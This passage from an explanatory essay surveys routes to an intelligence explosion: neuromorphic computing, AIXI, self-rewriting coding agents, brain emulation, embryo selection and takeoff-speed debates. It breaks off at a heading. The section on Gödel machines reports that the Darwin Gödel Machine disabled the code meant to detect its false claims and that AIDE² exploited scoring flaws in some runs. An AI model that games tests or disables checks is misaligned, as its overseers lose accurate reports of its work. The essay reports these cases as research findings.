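Other researchers copy the way brain cells send signals. In an ordinary neural network every unit passes on a number at every step, while in a spiking network a unit sends nothing until its charge passes a threshold. Suppose a unit keeps 90% of its charge from one step to the next, receives 0.4 at every step and has a threshold of 1. Its charge is 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, when it sends a spike and starts again from zero. Neuromorphic chips are designed so that silent units use almost no energy, usually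 by keeping memory and processing together as the brain does. Intel's Hala Point, the largest neuromorphic machine when it appeared in 2024, simulates up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons on at most 2,600 watts. The human brain has about 75 times as many neurons and uses less than a hundredth of the power.

Spiking networks are difficult to train. Deep learning works by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error, but a small change usually has no effect on whether a unit spikes. Researchers often get around this by treating the threshold as gradual during training, which makes the training a form of deep learning. In 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead converted existing language models into a spiking design called SpikingBrain, which performed about as well as comparable open models. The conversion took only about 150 billion tokens of further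 training, because the existing models had already been trained on trillions of tokens, as new language models are.

There is no good evidence that spiking networks, with or without neuromorphic chips, can do AI research better than ordinary networks can. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, says in *Transformer* that people may not be better learners than machines in general, only better at learning what matters to people, such as recognising faces. If so, copying these human biases into a machine would do little to improve its AI research.

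New hardware could also slow the improvement loop. A successor that ran on today's chips could use them immediately, but one that needed neuromorphic chips would have to wait for somebody to design and manufacture them in large numbers, and further improvements might need another round of chips. Analogue chips, which compute with continuous physical quantities such as voltages, could have an even more serious drawback, because no two are exactly alike and weights that suit one may not work on another. AI that ran on them might therefore lose perfect copying, which Genewein and colleagues list as one of the main advantages of digital AI. A company might have to train each automated researcher separately, whereas it could train one digital researcher and copy it a million times. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to cause a very fast takeoff, but he is describing an algorithm that would run on ordinary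 chips.

### The uncomputable ideal

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised around 2000, is a mathematical description of the most intelligent agent possible. Legg and Hutter score an agent π by its performance in every computable environment μ:

intelligence of π = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

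AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with the same preference for simple ones. It rules out or gives less weight to environments that don't fit what it observes, and always chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all that remain. It explores only when the information is likely to increase its later reward. Genewein and colleagues report that AIXI also learns from as little data as any agent could, on average. But it would need unlimited compute, and no computer can carry out the calculation exactly. A simplified version from 2011 learned noughts and crosses and a reduced form of Pac-Man.

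AIXI isn't a theory of self-improvement, although people often mention it in that context. It has nothing to improve, because it is already the best agent by definition. It also can't consider changes to its own program, because it models only computable environments and AIXI isn't computable, so none of those environments can contain it. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this.

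The theory offers two hints about an intelligence explosion. First, simple approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains in intelligence, so a machine that relied on them would improve more and more slowly. Second, a model that predicts text well has in effect learned to compress it, and Genewein and colleagues see pretraining as a rough but practical version of the predictor inside AIXI. They think this gives some reason to believe that deep learning could advance a long way, though they call the argument incomplete.

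### Proof replaced by testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a design for a program that rewrites itself. It starts with a formal description of its own code, hardware, environment and goal. While one part of the program works on the task, another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would earn more reward than continuing with the present code. If it finds one, the program makes the change. Continuing with the present code includes searching for better rewrites, so the program wouldn't make a small improvement now if waiting for a better one had a higher expected reward. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

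Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does anything useful. As Genewein and colleagues point out, it needs complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some true statements have no proof, so it could miss good changes. A worse problem in practice is that nobody can prove, for example, that a new training method will produce a better model, because that depends on messy facts about the data and the world. A machine that required such a proof would probably never adopt the method.

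The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests each change instead of requiring a proof. It is a coding agent, which is a language model with software for tasks such as editing files and running programs. The agent proposes and makes a change to its own software, then takes a programming test. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including mediocre ones, because these sometimes lead to good ones. In about two weeks, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. It did worse when the same version made all the changes, so some of the gain came from getting better at self-modification. In one experiment, it cheated by disabling the code meant to detect its false claims.

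Later agents reduce the resources spent on testing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a version by how well its descendants perform, since a version that programs well may be poor at producing better versions. ELITE (November 2026) runs no programming tests while it improves. It produces several modified versions, compares their code, and merges the compatible changes. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports how the three agents did on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, where the starting agent scored 60%.

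| Agent | Final score | Time taken, relative to ELITE |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 8.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 3.2 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 1 |

ELITE made the loop much shorter but lost one to three percentage points. Testing matters so much because it is most of the work. Huxiu cites a study in which checking the changes took between 75% and 94% of the total cost. In that case, an AI that could think of changes at no cost would make each improvement at most a quarter cheaper.

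AIDE² (September 2026), a research agent, applies the idea to AI research itself. It studies its own code, modifies it, and tests the result on AI research tasks, and each accepted version carries out the next round. According to Huxiu, it found seven successive improvements in eight days without human help, while a new language model takes months. On four sets of tasks that it hadn't practised on, the final version matched or beat an agent that human engineers had tuned. On another set, it exploited flaws in the scoring in 32% of runs, down from 55%. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the loop that Good described. But seven improvements don't show acceleration unless each makes the next one larger or quicker. The result also comes from a preprint.

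None of these agents change the language model's weights, which limits how much they can improve. Huxiu describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited them directly. Its score on new mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it improved for eight consecutive rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. The result weakens the claim that deep-learning systems can't improve networks they can't read, but the gain was small and nobody has shown that the method works more generally.

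The programs that come closest to Yudkowsky's seed AI therefore run on language models. If language models stopped improving, these agents could keep improving the software around the model for a while, but they would have no obvious way to replace the model itself.

### How many of these are deep learning?

Most of these designs still use deep learning or depend on a model trained with it. Only Monty, purely symbolic programs, AIXI and the original Gödel machine clearly do without it, and none of them has come close to automating AI research.

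| Family | Still deep learning? | Less data or compute? | AI research so far | Improvement loop compared with language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract world models | Yes | Small models are cheap, but large ones need huge amounts of video | No evidence | Similar, or longer if it needs robots |
| Learning from experience | Yes, in nearly all current work | No human text, but far more experience | Found a better learning rule, in a search that people set up | Hours in a simulator, much longer in the real world |
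| Neurosymbolic systems and program synthesis | Partly, since a neural network usually guides the search | Few examples, but a lot of searching | Small gains in the speed of AI training | Short where tests are quick |
| Brain-inspired designs | Spiking networks usually, Monty no | Less energy, and perhaps less data | No evidence | Longer if it needs new chips |
| Gödel machine and AIXI | No | AIXI needs the least data and unlimited compute | None | Unknown, since nobody has built a useful one |
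| Self-modifying agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, they run on language models | No, they add to a language model's costs | Improved their own research software | Days, but the model underneath usually stays the same |

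## Could an explosion start from brains or organisations?

An intelligence explosion could start without newly designed minds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of the book, he thinks having several paths makes it more likely that one will succeed. A reader of a companion summary, *SRG 4*, objected that only AI and emulations have much room to grow, and that the paths are not independent.

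Reaching superintelligence also wouldn't necessarily lead to an explosion, which requires each improvement to speed up the next. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to yield superintelligence and biological enhancement may yield a weak form of it. Enhanced people and better organisations could speed up work on AI and brain emulation.

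### Copying a brain without understanding it

In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a particular brain and build a computer model detailed enough to behave like it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices through microscopes. Experts at a 2007 workshop mostly thought the images would have to show details about 5 nanometres across, because the thinnest nerve fibres measure 50 nanometres or less.

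In translation, software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses (connections to other neurons) and estimates properties such as how easily it fires. The result is a model of that particular brain. A computer then runs the model and connects it to a simulated body and surroundings.

Brain emulation doesn't require a theory of intelligence. The builders need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to the others, but they don't need to know why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is. Bostrom writes in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, that emulation needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. Emulation could therefore work even if nobody ever learns how to design a general intelligence.

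The plan assumes builders can ignore details below some level. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most workshop participants expected to need something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemicals inside the cells. If details at smaller and smaller scales kept having important effects, no practical model would reproduce the brain.

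The model also has to work like the brain, not just imitate its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

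### How far has emulation got?

A complete map of the connections in a brain is called a connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete connectomes only for very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the connections | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | Reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete adult maps | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
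| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with reconstruction under way | Reproduce some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 120,000 neurons | Pieces of cortex with partly guessed connections |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very simplified neurons in realistic numbers |

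Brain maps have become much cheaper. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, partly because AI now does most of the tracing. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. The tracing software uses deep learning, but it would keep working if deep learning stalled.

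Working out what a brain does from its connections is harder. Researchers have had the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm faithfully. Recordings of living brains would help, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that recording technology has improved about a hundredfold in 25 years. But no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. Researchers also rarely have both activity recordings and a map of the connections from the same animal.

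Learning is another problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post, points out that BAAIWorm, the most advanced worm model, can move but can't learn, because its synapses never change. To find the rules by which synapses change, researchers would like to watch the same synapses for hours or days, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. A human emulation with frozen synapses might behave normally for a few seconds or minutes, too short to do any research.

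In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded* (2026). Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, reports that the claim reached millions of people before the company explained its methods, and argues that the field needs agreed standards for success. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes neuroscientists' objections. Eon had joined existing models of the fly's brain and body, and seemed to have no model of the nerve cord that connects them.

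The critics also showed that the wrong brain can easily produce lifelike movement. *The digital sphinx* connected a worm's brain to a fly's body in a simulator and trained the combination by reinforcement learning until it, too, moved like a fly. Eon's video is therefore very weak evidence that its model works like a fly's brain.

Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, gives rough dates for brain emulation in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. If researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding might bring these dates forward.

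### An economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what could happen after that. He calls an emulated person an "em". It takes decades to raise and train a human researcher, but a company could copy a trained em like any other file. Hanson expects employers to make huge numbers of copies of the few hundred most productive people. Ems could also think faster on faster hardware, and he expects a typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed.

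The feedback comes from being able to manufacture workers. If a company today doubles its machines, it soon runs short of people to operate them. In Hanson's economy, factories make computers, the computers run more ems (emulated human brains), and the ems build more factories. He guesses that the economy would double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times as large after a year. The ems could do this without being any cleverer than the best humans.

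Whether this could happen depends on how much an emulation costs to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it would cost $40,000 an hour. It could run at up to about five times human speed, beyond which the chips couldn't finish each step of the calculation in time. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 might run 5,000 emulations, which would do the work of about 25,000 people. These figures are rough, and Claude helped produce many of them.

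On these numbers, Hanson's economy couldn't start with today's hardware, but nobody expects human emulations this decade. If the price of computing keeps falling by a third each year, an hour of em labour will drop from $40,000 to about $5 by 2048, which would be cheaper than human labour in rich countries. Running an em a thousand times as fast as a human thinks would be much harder, because the chips also have to exchange signals at every step, and cheaper computing doesn't make signals travel faster. The largest simulation so far, in 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons at about 1/120 of human speed.

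The same post concludes that emulations would have little effect on the arrival of superintelligence. It predicts AGI within 20 years and emulation at least about a year later, by which time AI would do the same work far more cheaply. The argument is convincing if AGI comes first. But if deep learning stalled and no other AI design replaced it, emulations would have no cheaper AI to compete with.

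Ems could also improve the software they run on, though perhaps not for long. The post estimates that an emulation would need 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 calculations a second, and cites Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that 10^15 might be enough for the brain's cognitive work. If that is the minimum, the ems could make their software 300 to 1,000 times as efficient, which is only eight to ten doublings. To go further, they would need better chips or a new kind of AI, as Chalmers also expected.

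Emulation could therefore start its own explosion, at least in the number and speed of researchers. Bostrom also thinks emulation research would probably help people build brain-inspired AI before anyone completed even a crude emulation.

### Selecting embryos

Biological enhancement could start with embryo selection. In fertility treatment, a clinic often creates several embryos and chooses one to implant. It can read each embryo's DNA and predict a trait such as intelligence by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated how much more intelligent a child could be if the parents chose the embryo with the highest prediction.

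They assumed that the predictions for one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Their table shows the gain for different amounts of selection.

| Selection | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
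| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for five generations | Under 65 |
| Best of 10, for ten generations | Under 130 |

Choosing from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, while repeating the selection adds much more. Technicians could repeat it in a laboratory by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combining them to make new embryos, and selecting again. Ten rounds might take only a few years, because nobody would have to grow up between rounds. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has reported a human birth from such an egg.

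The table also assumes much better genetic predictions than anyone could make in 2014. The studies that *SRG 4* cites could predict only 1% or 2% of the variation in intelligence, although common genetic variants seemed to account for about half. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that screening embryos with current technology would raise IQ by about 2.5 points. They found that better predictions would help more than extra embryos. The gains for ten generations are especially uncertain, because that much selection would produce combinations of genes that no living person has.

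In the discussion of *SRG 4*, a reader rewrote Good's argument with people in place of machines. The reasoning is the same, but people take much longer to produce than machines do. Suppose each generation doubles the productivity of research and takes 25 years to grow up and train. Productivity then rises 16-fold in a century. An AI that improves by 10% every three months improves more than 16-fold in seven and a half years.

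Repeated selection in the laboratory would make each step larger, but the children would still have to grow up before they could improve the method. By Ord's theorem, that minimum delay rules out a mathematical singularity. It also makes an explosion in the ordinary sense of a rapid rise very unlikely, because it allows only a few large jumps in a century.

Enhanced people are more likely to matter as AI researchers. Bostrom argues in The Conversation that they would bring machine superintelligence closer, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. But a child from an embryo chosen in 2026 would start research in about 2051. The rule that Alexander applies to paradigms gives only a 26% chance (9/34) that no other discovery as big as the transformer will have been made by then. Enhancement would help most if the search for a successor to deep learning took several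 decades.

### Connecting brains to computers

Current brain-computer interfaces mostly restore lost abilities. In 2021 a man with paralysed hands wrote 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting while software decoded signals from electrodes in his brain. In 2023 a similar device turned a woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These devices transmit the movements a person is trying to make, such as the strokes of a letter or the motions of the mouth.

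Implants that send signals into the nervous system do equally specific jobs. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes so a deaf person can follow speech. Deep brain stimulators send regular electrical pulses that reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Neither gives its user new knowledge or improves their reasoning.

*SRG 4* explains that Bostrom doubts brain-computer interfaces will go much further for healthy people. Brain surgery is risky, and eyes and hands are already good at exchanging information with a computer. A phone already gives a person fast arithmetic and a near-perfect record of the past. The main limit is probably how quickly the brain can use the information it receives. Sending ideas directly from one brain to another would be even harder, because each brain represents concepts differently.

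A more hopeful commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* thinks brain-computer interfaces could plausibly arrive before superintelligent AI. In this scenario, doctors would first use them to treat blindness and mental illness, and healthy volunteers would follow. That could persuade people to accept the surgery, but it wouldn't make their brains work faster.

Interfaces are therefore unlikely to cause an explosion on their own. If the computer at the other end did most of the thinking, AI would be driving the improvement. Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that people who wanted to match the speed and capacity of machines would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. Tiny devices might replace a person's neurons one at a time, each copying the behaviour of the cell it replaced, until the person was an emulation. Short of that, interfaces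 could at most help researchers work a little faster.

### Organisations of people and of AI

Human organisations already do things that no individual can. Bostrom suggests improving them through better communication, better incentives, less bureaucracy and new ways of combining what their members know. He also considers the internet a candidate for a superintelligent network. Better organisations would help people do AI research, but their members would stay much the same, and training more people takes decades. An explosion from better organisations therefore seems unlikely without AI.

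An organisation of AI systems would not have this limit. Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence could arise from a large number of cooperating AGI agents, even if each was only about as capable as a person. The agents might form an automated company with a plan and a division of labour. They might also trade in a market, where prices would direct computing power to the most useful work without anyone in charge.

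AI systems could also run a large organisation from the centre more easily than people can. Suppose 10,000 employees each write a 5,000-word report. A chief executive reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 400 days to read them all, so human companies rely on layers of managers who pass on summaries. A fast AI, or many copies of one, could read every report and reply to each employee.

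Genewein and colleagues trace the intelligence of human groups mainly to working in parallel and having members with different skills. Today's AI collectives do plenty of work in parallel, but their members differ little in skill because most are copies of one model with different instructions. The agents may also spread one another's mistakes.

A collective of agents could improve itself recursively if it used the resources saved by specialisation to add agents. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human history, in which Einstein could work on relativity because other people grew his food. Suppose specialisation reduces the computing power that each agent needs by 20%. The same computers can then run 25% more agents, which allows more specialised roles. If every round saves another 20%, the collective is about nine times as large after ten rounds. But if the saving halves each round,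 the collective never grows by more than about 54%.

A collective of this kind could start an explosion if its members also improved the models they ran on. This requires AGI, but no new paradigm beyond whatever produced it. If deep learning stalls at roughly the human level, collectives are a way to continue making progress. If it stalls well below that level, for example because models can't judge which research is worth doing, a million copies may all share that weakness.

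People could do the work that AI can't. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, one reader argued that a team of humans with steadily improving weak AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. After a stall, such a team's AI would get cheaper but no better. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if the cost of running a fixed amount of AI work falls fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1,000 in ten years. Most of that saving comes from better algorithms, which might also stop improving. With cheaper hardware alone, the work would cost about $17 million. A company could still use far more AI than it can now, but it would need people for everything the models couldn't do, and cheaper chips wouldn't give it more people.

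## How fast would takeoff be, and does it need recursive self-improvement?

The speed of a takeoff depends on how much effort goes into improving the machines and on how strongly they resist improvement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes this as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. Suppose a team puts in 100 units of effort a year and each point of improvement takes 10 units, so the system gains 10 points a year. It would gain 100 points a year if the effort rose tenfold or if each point took only one unit. Recursive self-improvement raises the effort, because the machines join the work. But recalcitrance can be low even if machines do none of the work, so a takeoff could be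 fast without recursive self-improvement.

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts points out that people who use these words rarely specify what has to happen for a takeoff to be complete.

### Why Bostrom expected a quick takeoff

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on speed, gives his reasons for thinking a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. Human-level AI would attract money and talent, which would increase the effort put into improving it. At a point he calls the crossover, the system's own work would start to drive most of its improvement, and the effort would then grow with its intelligence. Meanwhile recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might fall. A project could buy more hardware, a machine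 that had just learned to read could read the whole internet, and one last insight might make everything else work.

He thought the other routes to superintelligence were less promising. Organisations have high recalcitrance, since a vast effort to improve them makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. The recalcitrance of brain emulation might fall after the first human emulation, because researchers could then edit software instead of scanning tissue.

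The summary's discussion points to a weakness in the case for falling recalcitrance. Cheap hardware and the internet can each give only a one-off boost, and developers would probably use them long before their AI reached human level. This happened with language models, which were trained on much of the internet while they were still poor at reasoning.

The crossover may also be further away than it sounds. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. More funding doesn't guarantee faster progress either. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but several measures of the technology's progress show surprisingly little response.

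The ratio holds by definition, so it doesn't determine how fast a takeoff would be. It also has no agreed units. One reader of the summary asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots is twice as intelligent, or only slightly more intelligent because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. The disagreements below are about how effort and recalcitrance would change, and several of the people involved assume different kinds of AI.

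### One project or the whole economy?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on a blog whether one project could take off and leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, and popularized a scenario in which a small team with little compute builds a seed AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Hanson thought progress came mostly from many small innovations, which spread as groups copy one another and trade. He therefore expected many projects to advance together, with none matching the capacity of the whole world.

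Hanson also asked why the argument for an explosion didn't apply to other tools that help people make better tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed using computers to build a toolset that would rapidly improve itself. Engelbart's laboratory did not get far ahead of everyone else, and his best ideas spread across the computer industry. Yudkowsky could answer that Engelbart's tools left his engineers' brains unchanged, while a seed AI would improve the system that makes the improvements.

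Much of the debate depends on where a project gets its inputs. *Superintelligence 6* compares two imaginary projects that start a tenth as large as the world economy and grow at the same initial pace. The one that supplies all its own inputs takes off much sooner than the one that at first relies mostly on outside help. Real AI companies buy their chips, electricity and much of their data, so they look more like the slower project. They are closer to the faster one if software improvements alone are enough for rapid growth.

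Yudkowsky developed his side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats the question as one about returns on investment. A system puts thought into improving its own thinking, and the outcome depends on how much extra thinking power it gets back. His main evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain machinery but less than a tenth of our effect on the world, so a small change in design must have produced an enormous gain in ability. This evidence concerns minds in general and doesn't depend on neural networks or hand-written code.

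Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that Hanson's position matters less than it did in 2008, because he expected the first human-level AIs to be brain emulations, and machine learning has advanced much faster than emulation. That weakens his forecast of an economy of emulations, but his argument about shared innovation doesn't depend on them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*.

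### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Christiano argues that before anybody builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Companies compete for every profitable improvement, so they are unlikely to all overlook a huge one until a single project finds it. AI would therefore change the world a great deal before superintelligence arrived. His argument applies to any technology that many capable groups are trying to improve, so it doesn't require language models.

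Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At today's growth of about 3% a year, output takes around 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. "Slow" is a misleading name, since even the slow case is far outside modern experience. Christiano guessed that AI capable of producing 50% annual growth would come years before AI capable of producing 100%.

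Yudkowsky disputed this in a 2021 discussion with Christiano. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly ended the human economy, because regulation and ordinary delays would stop weaker systems from having much effect. He accepted that some earlier system would always resemble the decisive one, but denied that it would have a similar impact. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a reactor that nearly could, but it produced almost nothing.

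They also disagreed about what the jump from chimpanzees to people implies for AI. Christiano thinks it implies little, because evolution didn't select animals for usefulness, whereas companies do try to make AI useful and will notice each gain along the way. Yudkowsky replied that the jump still shows that a few changes to a brain can open up a huge range of abilities at once. Christiano is right that companies search differently from evolution, but this supports his view only if useful intermediate designs exist for them to find.

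World output is an imperfect measure of takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and have no visible effect on total output until it made up a large part of the economy. Suppose output is 100, of which AI produces 1, and that AI's part quadruples every year while everything else grows by 3%. Output over the next four years is 106, 121, 172 and 367. It more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled over the four years before that. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

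### Forecasts that start from compute

Tom Davidson tried to calculate the speed of takeoff with a compute-based model. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides about the approach, distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI improves around the human level, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. Christiano's test combines the two.

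In the model, an AI system's ability depends on effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of people's tasks. That raises profits, attracts investment in more chips, and speeds up research on hardware and software. The added investment and faster research then increase effective compute further.

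The feedback therefore starts long before AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which might do 1% of the work of creating a new AI. If AI does 1% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes 1.01 times as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, and at 95% it goes twenty times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, even if automation proceeds smoothly.

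*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's probabilities for different takeoff speeds, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. The probabilities depend on which work he measures.

| Time from AI doing 20% of the work to 100% | Cognitive work in the world economy | AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | Not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
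| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The takeoff looks faster in the middle column because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research early. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it would be doing more than a fifth of the research, and progress would already be speeding up. His model requires AI to contribute to research, but it doesn't require a seed AI or a single moment when self-improvement begins. It also depends on more effective compute continuing to produce more ability. If deep learning stalled because more compute stopped doing so, the model would no longer give a path to AGI.

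### AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which language-model agents take over AI research and produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* calculates the speed of takeoff by estimating how long human researchers would need to make each software advance without help from AI, and then how much AI would speed them up.

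For humans alone, it estimates 19 years from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, meaning an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research. The remaining step to superintelligence would take another 95 years. AI makes research 25 times as fast at the start of this period, 250 times at the superintelligent researcher and 2,000 times at the end. A simple way to combine these numbers is to assume that the speed rises by the same percentage with each human year's worth of progress. If Y years of work begin at speed m and end at speed n, they then take:

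Y × (1/m − 1/n) / ln(n/m)

The 19 years shrink to about three and a half months and the 95 years to about two. Nearly all of this speedup comes from recursive self-improvement, without which the same route would take more than a century.

The 95-year estimate is extremely uncertain, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. With the same speed-ups, 2.4 years of work would take a day and a half, and a million years would take almost 1,700 years. The forecast's range for the arrival of superintelligence reflects this uncertainty, running from June 2027 to after 2100. So the scenario's short takeoff depends less on the power of the feedback than on a guess about how much research is left.

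Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the sceptics' view that if AI progress has to wait for chips, and chips for factories and permits, AI will gradually improve, automate more of the economy and take off over decades. The AI 2027 team replies that better researchers would get more out of existing chips, citing their estimate that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms. But compute was also growing over that period, and the better algorithms may have depended on it.

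The authors have since moved their dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An AI counts as an automated coder when a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project shortened its timelines slightly more in a later update that year.

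These revisions mostly concern when takeoff starts. A forecaster can move the predicted date of the automated coder by several years without changing the length of the takeoff. But the forecasters' reason for the 2025 delay was about feedback, so it counts against a strong early acceleration as well as an early date.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect no takeoff of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to unfold over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and getting people to adopt the products. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, because their owners first had to reorganise buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that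 organisations using AI will have to change too, and will move slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made a related objection to Bostrom. He argued that faster thinking can't speed up progress very much because slower processes, such as experiments, soon become the limit. Both points apply to any AI paradigm, since hospitals would be just as cautious about a brain-like AI as about a language model.

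But slow adoption limits the impact of AI more than its capabilities. An AI company can use a new model for its own research before any hospital adopts it. If research on AI software can run largely inside one company, the economy could change slowly for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while AI in the laboratory improves very quickly. Their view rules out a fast takeoff only if improving AI also depends on slow processes outside the company, for example because systems have to learn from real use.

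### Byrnes's jump without feedback

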